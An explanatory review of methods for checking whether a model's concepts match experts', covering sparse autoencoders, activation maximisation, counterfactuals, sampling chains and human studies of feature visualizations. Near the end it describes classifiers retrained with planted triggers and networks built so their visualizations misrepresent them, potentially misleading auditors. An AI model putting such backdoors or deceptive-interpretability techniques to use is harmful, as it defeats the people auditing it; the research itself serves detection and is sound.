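# Expert Review of Model-Generated Examples as a Test of Whether a Model's Concepts Match Human Ones

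## What does it mean for a model's concept to differ from a human one?

Expert review of model-generated examples tests whether an AI model uses a concept the way experts do. A researcher asks the model for an example, such as a slant rhyme or a photograph of a melanoma, and a poet or dermatologist judges whether the result is one. The models are neural networks, which learn from data. Nobody gives such a network a definition of melanoma. It learns some way of telling melanomas from other marks on the skin, which may differ from the dermatologist's.

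Comparing a model's concept with a human one requires a definition of "concept" that applies to both. A concept is usually defined minimally, as a rule, explicit or not, that sorts cases into instances and non-instances. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) write one person's or one model's version of a concept as a function f: X → {0, 1}, where X is the set of all possible cases and f assigns 1 to instances and 0 to the rest. By this definition, "haiku" is a concept because it sorts poems, but "Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809" is not, because it is a fact that doesn't classify anything.

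The cases that get a 1 make up the concept's extension. Grindrod (2026) points out in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* that philosophers have long used extensions to represent what words mean. A drawback of this definition is that it treats two different rules as one concept whenever they pick out exactly the same cases. But it lets anyone compare two extensions by going through cases, without settling what a concept really is.

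A concept mismatch is a systematic difference between the extension a model uses and the one the relevant experts use (though experts do not always agree on theirs). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch as the share of cases that fall in only one of the two extensions, counting both the instances the model misses and the non-instances it wrongly includes. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way, which is a systematic difference, whereas someone who miscounts once has made a slip. Human misunderstandings tend to be few and regular like this, and exams depend on that regularity, but a model's misunderstandings need not be few or regular.

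### Where to read a model's concept

Researchers can't test a model on every possible case, so they infer its concept from a sample. They can show the model cases and ask whether each one is an instance of the concept. They can ask it to produce an instance, or to alter a case until it becomes one. They can also examine which inputs parts of the network respond to.

A model's definition of a concept, its judgments of examples and the examples it generates are not always consistent. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, and it correctly answered that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. They then gave it a four-line poem with a missing word that had to rhyme with "out", and it filled in "soft". When asked whether "out" rhymes with "soft", it correctly answered no.

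A researcher who looked only at a model's answers might also list different concepts from one who looked only at its internal representations. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built 1,600 puzzles in which a solver sees small coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to new grids. Each puzzle is based on one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", and an independent annotator named the intended concept for 96.75% of them. The better open models solved around 60% of the test grids for "inside and outside". But in the models' internal representations, the puzzles clustered mainly by what happens to the objects (recolouring, removal, movement), and a puzzle about containment sat close to unrelated puzzles that used the same operation. The models may still have a concept of containment, since a network can hold information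 that has little effect on how its representations cluster.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, and each number is the activity of one neuron. In language models, a single neuron rarely stands for one concept. Most neurons respond to several things that have nothing obvious in common, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation, as Grindrod sets it out, is that the network has more things to encode than it has neurons, so it stores each as a pattern spread over many neurons. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of possible activity, and researchers call it a feature when they hope it stands for one concept. This report uses "unit" to mean either a neuron or a feature.

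To find features, researchers usually train a second, small network called a sparse autoencoder. It approximates the model's activity x at some layer as a sum, x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …, where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a feature's direction, and fᵢ(x) is that feature's activity, which can be zero but not negative. Training penalises both poor reconstruction and total feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each input with a few features from a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the activity of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text.

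A feature's extension, in the sense above, is the set of inputs on which its activity is greater than zero. Raising that threshold shrinks the extension, so a claim that a feature is "about" coffee always depends on the choice of threshold. The claim is also about one part of a network, and a model can answer every question about coffee correctly even if no single feature in it matches the concept.

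### Kinds of mismatch

In the plainest case, the model's concept is broader than the human one. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) studied features in Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. One feature had the machine-written description "references to coffee" but also activated on the word "coffin". The overlap affected what the model wrote. When the researchers suppressed the feature and gave the model a sentence about lowering something at a funeral, it avoided "coffin" and used words like "casket". The feature might be better described as "words containing coff", in which case the mismatch is partly an error in the description.

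Another coffee feature in the same model was too narrow. It activated on "coffee" and "espresso" but not on "ristretto", "crema" or "portafilter". The way sparse autoencoders are trained can cause such gaps. Every pig is a mammal, so a text about pigs should activate both a pig feature and a mammal feature. But training penalizes activity, and the penalty is lower if one feature represents "pig" and another represents "mammal, except pigs". Researchers call this feature absorption. According to *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5% that other features represent instead. The information is still in the network, but a person who relied on that one feature would miss those words.

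A model's concept can also have a shifted boundary, so that it excludes some cases the human concept includes and includes others the human concept excludes. Zhang and colleagues searched 36 sparse autoencoders for the feature closest to each letter of the alphabet, meaning the most selective one that still fired on 70% of the tokens beginning with that letter. The tokens that activated the feature approximately matched the tokens beginning with the letter in only 5% of the comparisons. The feature for b also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". In one autoencoder, the feature for s missed 682 tokens that begin with s. These features track something like "the letter near the start", which is close enough to "begins with the letter" to pass a casual check.

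Sometimes a model relies on a spurious attribute, a property that occurs with the concept in the data the model has seen but is not part of the concept. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave several models grid puzzles of the kind described above and asked them to state the rules. In one puzzle the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. The colour numbers were an arbitrary code for turning pictures into text. The rule fitted every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

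One unit in a model can respond to two human concepts. A much-discussed neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Whether the neuron mixes two concepts is disputed. Nick Cammarata argued in 2026 that it detects a single shape that cats and cars have in common. Zhang and colleagues see no conflict between the two accounts, because a unit counts as mixed only relative to a list of human concepts. That seems right, and it also applies to the coffee and coffin feature, which has one meaning if the list includes "coff" and two if it doesn't.

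In the last kind of difference, the model has a concept with no human counterpart. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, cite move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The move surprised strong players, and it may have rested on a pattern that no human player had thought of. People can learn some concepts of this kind, as four top chess grandmasters did with new concepts drawn from the program AlphaZero. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the term "alien concepts" for those that have no effective translation. No one knows how many of these exist. Hewitt and colleagues expect even the concepts that people and machines seem to share to differ on close inspection, but they treat this as a premise and do not test it.

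### Why a good test score can hide a mismatch

Researchers usually test a trained model by measuring its accuracy on cases held back from training. Suppose a hospital's test set has 1,000 photographs of skin lesions, of which 100 show melanomas, and its doctors usually lay a ruler beside a lesion that worries them. A ruler appears in 98 of the melanoma photographs and in 5 of the others. A model that answers "melanoma" whenever it detects a ruler, and ignores the skin, makes 7 mistakes and scores 99.3%. Its concept is "ruler" rather than "melanoma", but the score can't reveal this because accuracy compares the two concepts only on the test cases, where they almost always agree.

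Testing the model on more photographs from the same hospital would not show whether it recognizes melanomas or the rulers beside them. Developers commonly split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so any coincidence in the first also holds in the second. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) criticize random splits for this reason in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*. They wrote many deliberately varied puzzles around each concept, so that a shortcut that solves one is likely to fail on another. A similar test for the hospital's model would include photographs of melanomas without rulers and of harmless moles with them.

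A model can pass even a varied test using the wrong concept. Beger and colleagues used the puzzles of Moskvichev and colleagues, and OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, produced the correct grid for 75.6% of them, against 73% for human participants. But about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that relied on something other than the intended concept, so its accuracy overstated how often it used that concept. The figure for human participants was about 7%. One puzzle asked for the colour in the middle of a row. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the values that occurred least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to be the right answer. The comparison with people is rough, because the people saw pictures while the models read numbers, and about 19% of the human rules for correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify.

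Generated examples let experts check a model's concept without relying on a test set, because the model supplies the cases. Suppose the hospital's model is made to generate a picture of a melanoma. If it draws a ruler on healthy skin, a dermatologist would spot the problem at once. But if it draws a ruler next to a convincing melanoma, as in its training photographs, the dermatologist would accept the picture and miss the mismatch.

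### Precision, recall and the cases a reviewer never meets

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error that matter separately here. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases are true instances of a concept, and the model accepts 90 cases, 81 of which are true. It has wrongly accepted 9 cases and missed 19 true ones.

| | True instances | Non-instances | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model accepts | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Model rejects | 19 | 891 | 910 |
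| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision, the share of accepted cases that are true instances, is 81 out of 90, or 90%. Recall, the share of true instances that the model accepts, is 81 out of 100, or 81%. Accuracy is higher, at 97.2%, mostly because the model correctly rejects 891 easy cases. A model that rejected everything would still have 90% accuracy. These measures also apply to a single feature. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a small worked example in which a feature for "starts with S" fires on 7 of the 10 words that start with S, so its recall is 70%.

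Both figures depend on which cases are counted. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule describing what their feature for b responded to. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 over the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. F1 combines precision and recall, and would be 0.85 for the model in the table.

Suppose that an expert reviews only the examples the model offers as instances. These come from the top row of the table, so the expert can find the 9 wrong inclusions, and should reject about one example in ten if the model draws evenly on everything it accepts. The model may well favour typical cases, and then some of the 9 may never appear. The expert will never see the 19 missed instances in the row below, however many examples the model produces, because the model classifies them as non-instances and so would not offer them when asked for an instance. A model with a narrower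 concept, which accepted just 40 cases, all of them true instances, would get a perfect review with a recall of 40%.

Studies of features often have the same limitation. Templeton and colleagues tested what they call specificity, or whether the concept is present when the feature is active. This measures precision, so a feature could pass even if it were inactive on most of the concept's instances.

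Experts can also ask the model for non-instances, which fall in the table's bottom row, but this is a slow way to find instances it wrongly rejects. Only 19 of the 910 rejected cases are true instances, so an expert would read about 48 cases for each one found. It is much faster for experts to write or collect instances without the model's help and then check which ones it rejects. If 100 such instances covered the concept's whole range, the model in the table would reject about 19. But if the experts supplied only textbook cases, the model would probably accept nearly all of them, and its recall would look higher than it is.

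## How can a model be made to show what it counts as an instance?

Each way of producing examples shows the expert a different part of the model's concept. Asking for an example in words tends to produce typical instances, like the melanomas in a textbook. Optimising an example to raise the model's "melanoma" score pushes it towards extremes that no patient has. Other methods search for the boundary, where a small change makes the model switch from "melanoma" to "mole". Every method also relies on a tool, such as a prompt or a second network, which affects the example in ways that an expert may mistake for the model's concept.

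### Asking in words

A researcher can ask a language model for an instance directly. Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, asked GPT-4 for the colours of six objects, including a strawberry, as three numbers for hue, saturation and lightness. They asked 500 times for each object, because a single answer would not show how widely the concept ranges. They compared the answers with colours that people had chosen with sliders in an earlier experiment. For strawberries, asking directly matched the spread of human choices better than the three more elaborate methods they tried. For lemons, however, GPT-4's most common shade when asked directly was 13.5 units from the most common human one, while the best of the other methods came within 3.2 units.

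A language model writes by picking likely continuations, so a simple request will usually produce a common example. Asked for a sunk cost fallacy, a model will probably describe someone sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The example is correct, but it is weak evidence about the model's concept, since the model may be repeating something from its training data. Adding conditions, such as excluding cases that involve money, steers the model away from textbook examples, but it also limits the sample to the kinds of cases the researcher thought of.

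Requests for non-instances need similar care. If a model gives "cat" and "telephone" as a pair that isn't a slant rhyme, the researcher learns almost nothing about its concept of slant rhyme. A near miss is more informative, so the researcher might ask for a pair that a beginner would wrongly call a slant rhyme, but the answer then also depends on how the model represents beginners. A model may also describe a case as borderline and still classify it the same way every time. The researcher can check this by asking the model to classify the case repeatedly, each time in a new conversation.

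### Optimising an input

An image classifier can't answer a request. It takes in a picture and returns scores. In 2009 Erhan and colleagues proposed a way round this, called activation maximisation, which keeps the network fixed and changes the picture. If a(x) is the activity of some unit when the network receives the image x, the aim is to find

x* = argmax a(x),

the image that makes the unit respond most. The search starts from random noise. The computer works out the gradient, which gives, for every pixel, how much a small change in it would raise or lower the activity. It then takes a small step in the direction that raises it:

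x ← x + η ∂a(x)/∂x,

where η is the size of the step. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat this 1,000 times per image. The unit can be a neuron deep inside the network or the output for a whole class. In the second case they maximise the raw score for the class and not its probability, because the probability of "melanoma" can also rise when the scores for everything else fall.

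Without further constraints the result usually looks like static. Natural images consist mostly of broad, smooth variation, whereas the gradient often points towards very fine patterns, to which networks are sensitive and people are not. So researchers add a regulariser R, a penalty on images that look wrong:

x* = argmax [a(x) − λR(x)],

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. One common choice of R adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages speckle. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used this penalty in 2017, along with two other devices. They built the image out of waves of different frequencies instead of separate pixels, and they shifted, scaled or rotated it slightly between steps, so that a pattern had to survive small movements to be worth adding. A method from 2023 called MACO goes further. It fixes the strength of each wave at the level found in natural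 images and lets the optimiser change only how the waves line up.

R improves the pictures by bringing in the researcher's own assumptions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise. The image x* is the peak of a probability distribution proportional to exp(a(x) − λR(x)), so the factor exp(−λR(x)) encodes an assumption about which images are plausible. If R penalises differences between pixels, the assumption is that plausible images are smooth. That would be a poor assumption for melanoma, because dermatologists look for an irregular network of fine pigmented lines. The penalty could erase those lines from the picture even if the classifier relied on them, in which case a dermatologist who objected that they were missing would be criticising R.

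Even with a better R, x* could be unrepresentative, because the peak of a distribution can be nothing like its typical members. If a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 1,000 times, the single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, yet practically every real run has about 600. Zhou and colleagues argue that images, which have far more than 1,000 dimensions, behave similarly, so x* may be a kind of superstimulus that has every trait the unit responds to, each at full strength. An expert who rejects x* has learned that the model's extreme is strange, but its ordinary instances could still be fine. One image also can't represent a unit that responds to several different things, so Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune developed a version of the method in 2016 that makes a separate image for each.

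### Picking examples from a dataset

The most common alternative to generating examples is to run a large collection of existing images or texts through the model and keep the ones on which the unit responds strongly. The expert then sees real examples, free of an optimiser's artefacts, but only those the collection contains. If it has no melanomas on dark skin, the expert won't learn how the unit responds to them.

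Real photographs also include whatever else was in front of the camera. If the top 20 images for a unit all show a melanoma with a ruler beside it, the expert can't tell which of the two the unit responds to. Zhu and Cangelosi count this in favour of optimisation, which adds whatever raises the unit's activity, while nothing in the process favours things that merely tend to accompany it. This is true of the a(x) term in the formula, but a regulariser modelled on natural images could make the ruler reappear.

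The selection method also affects which examples the expert sees. Taking the top few images shows only the most extreme cases in the collection. Taking every image above a threshold gives mostly images that only just pass, because strong responses are rare, so a slightly different threshold can admit a quite different set. Using artificial two-dimensional data, Zhou and colleagues compared a threshold with a gradual reweighting that favours strong responses without excluding weak ones. At the highest of three settings, with the average response matched, a small change of setting altered the thresholded sample nearly twice as much as the reweighted one (0.035 against 0.019, on a scale where 1 means no overlap). Showing the expert examples from several levels of activity, labelled by level, makes the review depend less on any one threshold.

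### Amplifying a feature while the model generates

Because a language model generates text, researchers can turn up one of its features and read the output. They start with the model's activity x at one layer, where a sparse autoencoder has found the feature's direction dᵢ and current activity fᵢ(x). To set the feature to a new value c, they add (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ to x at every token, which leaves the rest of the activity unchanged. Templeton and colleagues held a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its highest observed value. When they asked the model about its physical form, they got the reply that it was the bridge.

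No ordinary text would have driven the feature that high, so the later layers were processing an input they had never received in training, which may explain some of the strangeness in the writing. The method also shows how a feature affects the output, which can differ from what the feature responds to in the input. For example, a feature that responds to rhymes in a poem may not make the model rhyme. For reviewing the model's concept, moderate values of c are probably more useful than very high ones, though very low values may leave the text unchanged.

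Most vision networks can't draw, so Zhou and colleagues borrowed a generator for theirs. They used a diffusion model, which makes a picture by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step their program estimates the finished picture, computes how to change it so that the chosen feature responds more strongly, and nudges the process that way. The aim is to sample from

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(βa(x)),

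where p(x) is the diffusion model's distribution of natural images and β sets the strength of the nudge. At β = 0 the feature has no influence, and as β grows the pictures shift towards images that activate it. Unlike activation maximisation, this produces a varied sample instead of one peak. Across 100 features of DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the guided pictures activated the features about as strongly as MACO's did (16.2 against 16.5 on average) and scored higher on an automatic measure of image quality (0.58 against 0.42).

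Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the borrowed generator favours natural-looking pictures and can miss unnatural patterns that the network relies on. A generator trained on few close-up photographs of skin might also produce unconvincing melanomas, regardless of what the classifier had learned. Guiding the generator with text distorts the pictures further. In one test, the researchers kept a feature's activity roughly constant, between 16 and 18, while increasing how closely the picture had to match a fixed caption. The content of the pictures changed greatly, so an expert would have been judging the caption more than the feature.

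### Crossing the boundary

Examples near the boundary are the most direct evidence of where a model divides instances from non-instances, but they are also the hardest for people to judge. Baum devised an algorithm that learns a concept by making up cases and asking whether each one is an instance. It did well when Baum and Lang tested it with another neural network supplying the answers, but it failed when they tried it with people in 1992, on handwritten digits. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) attributes the failure to people's very inconsistent answers. When the algorithm tried to locate the line between "5" and "7", it typically asked them about a random-looking blur midway between the two.

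That experiment was meant to teach the machine a human concept, whereas an expert review examines the machine's concept. Both face the same difficulty, because a person's judgment of a blurry example reveals little if they might reverse it the next day. Angluin and colleagues therefore studied algorithms that accept "I don't know" as an answer and may then classify the case either way. Awasthi and Kanade (2012), in *Learning using Local Membership Queries under Smooth Distributions*, instead restricted the algorithm to questions about cases close to real ones.

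Counterfactual pairs also stay close to real cases. The researcher starts from a real item x and looks for the nearest item x′ that the model f classifies differently:

x′ = argmin d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

where d is some measure of distance. Taken literally, this formula gives useless answers for images, because tiny changes to many pixels, invisible to a person, can flip a classifier. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) traces the problem to images that lie slightly outside the space of real ones, and concludes that a counterfactual has to be a possible case at least as much as a near one.

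Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration builds both requirements into the training of a generator. The generator G receives an image x and a target c for the classifier's output, and returns an altered image G(x, c). DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used ten targets, from "0 to 0.1" up to "0.9 to 1", for classifiers that estimate how likely a skin lesion is to be malignant. Training pursues three aims at once:

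- **Realism.** A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated images from real ones, and G incurs a penalty when the discriminator succeeds.
- **A changed prediction.** G incurs a penalty for the gap between the target and f(G(x, c)), the classifier's actual output for the new image.
- **Closeness to the original.** If G receives its own altered image together with the original's output as the target, it should restore the original. The penalty, as *DISSECT* (2021) gives it, is ‖x − G(G(x, c), f(x))‖₁, the sum of the differences between pixels.

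The third aim stops G from replacing the lesion with a different one, because G could not then recover the original. The weight given to this aim controls how much G changes the image. DeGrave and colleagues lowered it from the suggested 100 to 3 so that a person could see the differences. The size of a difference therefore partly reflects their choice of weight.

DeGrave and colleagues also changed the discriminator to discourage spurious changes. The original discriminator compared each generated image with real images that had received the same output from the classifier. Suppose rulers are common in photographs the classifier rates as malignant, although the classifier ignores rulers. G could then fool the discriminator more easily by drawing a ruler in every "malignant" image, and a dermatologist would wrongly conclude that the classifier relied on rulers. The new discriminator compares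 generated images with real images of every kind. Drawing a ruler no longer makes an image seem more realistic, doesn't help produce the desired prediction, and makes the original image harder to restore, so training favours changing only attributes that affect the prediction.

This encourages the intended behaviour in G but does not guarantee it. G may alter two attributes together when only one matters, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether darker skin in some "malignant" images represented skin tone or lighting. G might also leave the same flaw in every image it makes. The researchers therefore compared a generated "benign" image with a generated "malignant" one, so that a flaw common to both would cancel out, and kept only pairs that fell on opposite sides of the classifier's threshold. In these pairs, dermatologists found both recognised signs of melanoma and irrelevant features.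 The researchers could check the effect of colour without G. When they tinted 20,260 real photographs, the classifiers' outputs moved in the directions the pairs had suggested.

Training one such generator took between a week and a month on a single graphics card. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) describes a method that takes less computation and needs no generator. It alters a real image to strengthen the response of a chosen unit. When the unit is the output for a class, the altered image can serve as a counterfactual, but no discriminator checks that it looks real.

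Language models can write their own counterfactuals, which are edited texts meant to change their answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten open models classify a text, edit it as little as possible to flip their own answer, and then classify the edited version. The models rated film reviews as positive or negative, and judged whether one sentence in a pair followed from the other. The share of successful flips rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. A model's claim that an edit would change its answer therefore needs to be checked by running the model on the edited text, particularly if the model is small.

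The wording of the request also affected the edits. When Kalyvas and colleagues asked the models to name the words behind their decision before editing those words, the edits were smaller, overlapped more often with passages that human annotators had marked as evidence, and changed the models' answers less often. An expert would probably have found these pairs of original and edited texts more sensible, even though they were a worse guide to how the models classify.

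### Chains of accepted and rejected proposals

A researcher could map a concept's typical cases by generating cases at random and asking the model about each, rather than relying on the examples the model produces most often. Zhu and colleagues tried this by asking GPT-4 whether random colours matched a strawberry. The method is feasible for colours, which take only three numbers to specify, but nearly every random image is visual noise, and a million of them might not include one picture of a melanoma.

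In 2007 Sanborn and Griffiths, in *Markov Chain Monte Carlo with People*, found a more efficient way to explore human concepts. Markov chain Monte Carlo is a family of methods for sampling from a distribution by taking many small steps, each of which depends only on the current position. Their participants saw two objects, the current one x and a slightly changed proposal x*, and chose which belonged to a category c. The chosen object became the current one, and the process repeated. If people choose the proposal with probability

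A = p(x*|c) / [p(x*|c) + p(x|c)],

and a step from x to x* is as likely to be proposed as the reverse, then the chain eventually visits objects in proportion to p(x|c), which is how strongly the person associates each object with the category. For example, if one colour is three times as probable as another, the person picks it in three out of four comparisons. The chain then moves towards it three times as readily as away from it, and so spends three times as long there.

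The rule doesn't have to hold exactly. People may pick the better option more consistently than the rule predicts. Sanborn and Griffiths represent this by raising each probability to a power γ above 1. The chain then samples from p(x|c)^γ, which has the same peaks but less spread. With γ = 2, the colour in the example would get nine times as many visits instead of three times as many. If a language model nearly always picked the better option, its concept would look narrower than it is.

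Sanborn and Griffiths tested the method on a concept they had taught the participants, so they knew what it should recover. Participants learned to tell fish-farm fish, whose heights clustered around an average, from ocean fish, which could be any height. Among the 40 participants whose data the researchers kept, the chains recovered the average height closely but overestimated the spread. The researchers also sampled stick-figure giraffes, horses, cats and dogs, each defined by nine numbers, and one participant's average figure for each animal looked like that animal. They compare the results to typicality ratings. The chains show which examples of a category are good ones, but other methods are better at finding the category's boundaries.

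Zhu and colleagues gave the same task to GPT-4, which chose between two colours shown in random order. Nine in ten proposed colours were close to the current one, and the rest could be any colour. They also tried a variant called Gibbs sampling, in which GPT-4 filled in one missing number of a colour at a time. Gibbs sampling settled within about ten rounds, much faster than the accept-or-reject chain. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) extends the idea to any set of variables that a researcher can describe in words, so it could in principle vary the parts of a medical case or a legal dispute.

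The accept-or-reject chain came closest to the spread of human colours for four of the six objects. But even the best results were far from a match, at 0.80 or more on a scale where 1 means no overlap. Some of that gap may be noise, since each chain had only 500 colours to spread over 1,800 bins. A bigger problem for expert review is that Zhu and colleagues judged the methods by how closely their results matched human ones. If GPT-4's concept of "lemon" differs from the human one, the most faithful method should reveal the difference and would score worse for doing so. The fish experiment avoided this problem because the researchers knew the right answer, which they didn't for GPT-4.

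Chains can also get stuck when a concept has two separate clusters, such as red and green apples, because every path between them runs through colours that the model would reject. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of the approach. Occasional long jumps help, as does starting several chains in different places and checking that they end up with similar samples. But if all the chains start near red, their samples may match without including any green apples.

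The table lists the part of the concept that each method mainly samples and the distortion most likely to mislead an expert.

| Method | Part of the concept sampled | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Typical instances; near misses or borderline cases on request | Familiar examples, and the wording of the request |
| Activation maximisation | The extreme | The regulariser's assumptions about plausible images |
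| Picking from a dataset | Strong responses among existing cases | Gaps and coincidences in the collection, and the choice of cut-off |
| Amplifying a feature in a language model | The feature's effect on writing, often at an extreme | Activity far outside the normal range |
| Guiding an image generator by a feature | Natural-looking images that activate the feature | The generator's own habits |
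| Counterfactual pairs | The boundary, near real cases | Attributes that change together, or edits that fail to flip the model |
| Sampling chains | Typical instances and their spread | Chains stuck in one cluster, and choices that don't follow the assumed rule |

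## Can people tell what a unit responds to from a synthetic image?

A feature visualization, the image that activation maximisation produces, is useful to a reviewer only if people can tell from it what the unit responds to. Since 2020, researchers have tested this by showing people a unit's synthetic images and asking them to predict how the unit responds to something new. The images help a little, but photographs that strongly activate the unit usually help at least as much, and some of the apparent benefit may come from a flaw in the most common test.

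### Synthetic images against photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people two ImageNet photographs, one that activated a unit of InceptionV1 very strongly and one that activated it very weakly, and asked which was which. For guidance, participants had nine synthetic images optimised to activate the unit as much as possible and nine optimised to activate it as little as possible. In another condition, intended only as a baseline, both sets were real photographs. The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. With photographs they were also more confident and, when they were right, almost four seconds faster.

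The results were similar whether the researchers chose units at random or chose ones with especially clear visualizations. In a second experiment, with 23 people, photographs still did better than synthetic images when participants saw only one strongly activating image per unit (73% against about 65%). Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to explain how a network handles natural images, so the test should measure that.

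This test couldn't expose the main weakness of photographs, which is that they can't show whether a unit responds to a melanoma or to the ruler beside it, or to a dog's eyes or its face. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether synthetic images help people isolate the cause. The researchers made two versions of photographs that strongly activated a unit, one with a square covered where this reduced the unit's activity most and one where it reduced it least. Participants had to pick the version that still activated the unit more.

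The analysis kept 50 crowd workers for each kind of reference image. They were right 60% of the time with no references, about 67% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with photographs and two other kinds of reference. The two lead authors, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher. Ignoring the references and always choosing the version with the main object uncovered would have scored 63%. The fixed-size square was a crude way to hide a feature, since it may have covered the dog's eye and half its face together. Still, synthetic images helped people no more than photographs did, even though this task should have suited synthetic images best.

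*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that none of the newer networks tested was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, which was then almost a decade old. The researchers repeated the test of picking between two photographs on 767 units from nine networks. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed their quality checks. Photographs helped people more than synthetic images in every network where they compared the two.

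The researchers also ran a harder version of the task on two of the networks, and its results are more worrying for a reviewer. In the original task, the test photographs were the most and least activating ones in the whole collection. When the researchers used slightly less extreme ones, from around the 99th percentile, accuracy with synthetic images fell almost to 50%, and accuracy with photographs also dropped sharply. A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do, so someone who understood the unit ought to recognise it. People seem to have learned from the synthetic images to spot only the few most extreme cases.

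### Looking for a planted trigger

In these studies, the researchers knew how active each unit was but not what it stood for. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, instead chose what the model would respond to. They retrained an image classifier on slightly falsified data so that it associated twelve triggers with the wrong classes. The triggers were four everyday objects, four small patches such as a smiley emoji, and four visual styles, such as elephant skin, applied to the whole picture. One trigger was a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada" in about 31% of the pictures that contained one, so the researchers knew that its concept of a cicada had a spurious attribute.

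Nine methods then produced images meant to reveal each trigger, and participants chose from eight possible triggers, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. A separate group of 100 participants saw each method's images, and another 100 saw the images from all nine. No single method led participants to the right trigger more than half the time overall, and all nine were poor at revealing the style triggers.

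Visualizations built out of waves, as in the 2017 method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, were among the worst, but those drawn by a small network to maximize the same output unit were among the best. The classifier was the same in both cases, so much of the difference came from how the image was built. Visualizing ten inner neurons that strongly promoted the wrong class worked less well than visualizing the class itself. The researchers think many of those neurons had little to do with the trigger.

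A real spurious attribute would probably be harder to find, because networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly and a reviewer would have no list of eight candidates to choose from. Twelve triggers are too few to rank the methods reliably, but even the best method often failed under these favourable conditions.

### How an image can misrepresent a unit

Participants may do badly because synthetic images are hard to read. But even an image that is easy to read may have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that this is possible in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks in which it happens.

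The researchers started with two units of InceptionV1, one for feathers and one for donuts, and added a small detector that tells photographs from the images that arise during activation maximization. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, because the optimization starts from noise and its images look artificial throughout. They then added a new unit that copies the feather unit when the input is a photograph and the donut unit when it is synthetic. Visualizing the new unit produces a donut, although among photographs it responds to feathers. By doing this for every output unit, the researchers could shuffle all the visualizations, while the network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

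Another method needs no detector. Synthetic images usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so the researchers added components that stay inactive at the activation levels photographs produce and dominate at higher levels. This gave all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50, another image classifier, nearly the same visualization without changing the classifier's accuracy. A company could in principle use these methods to mislead an outside auditor.

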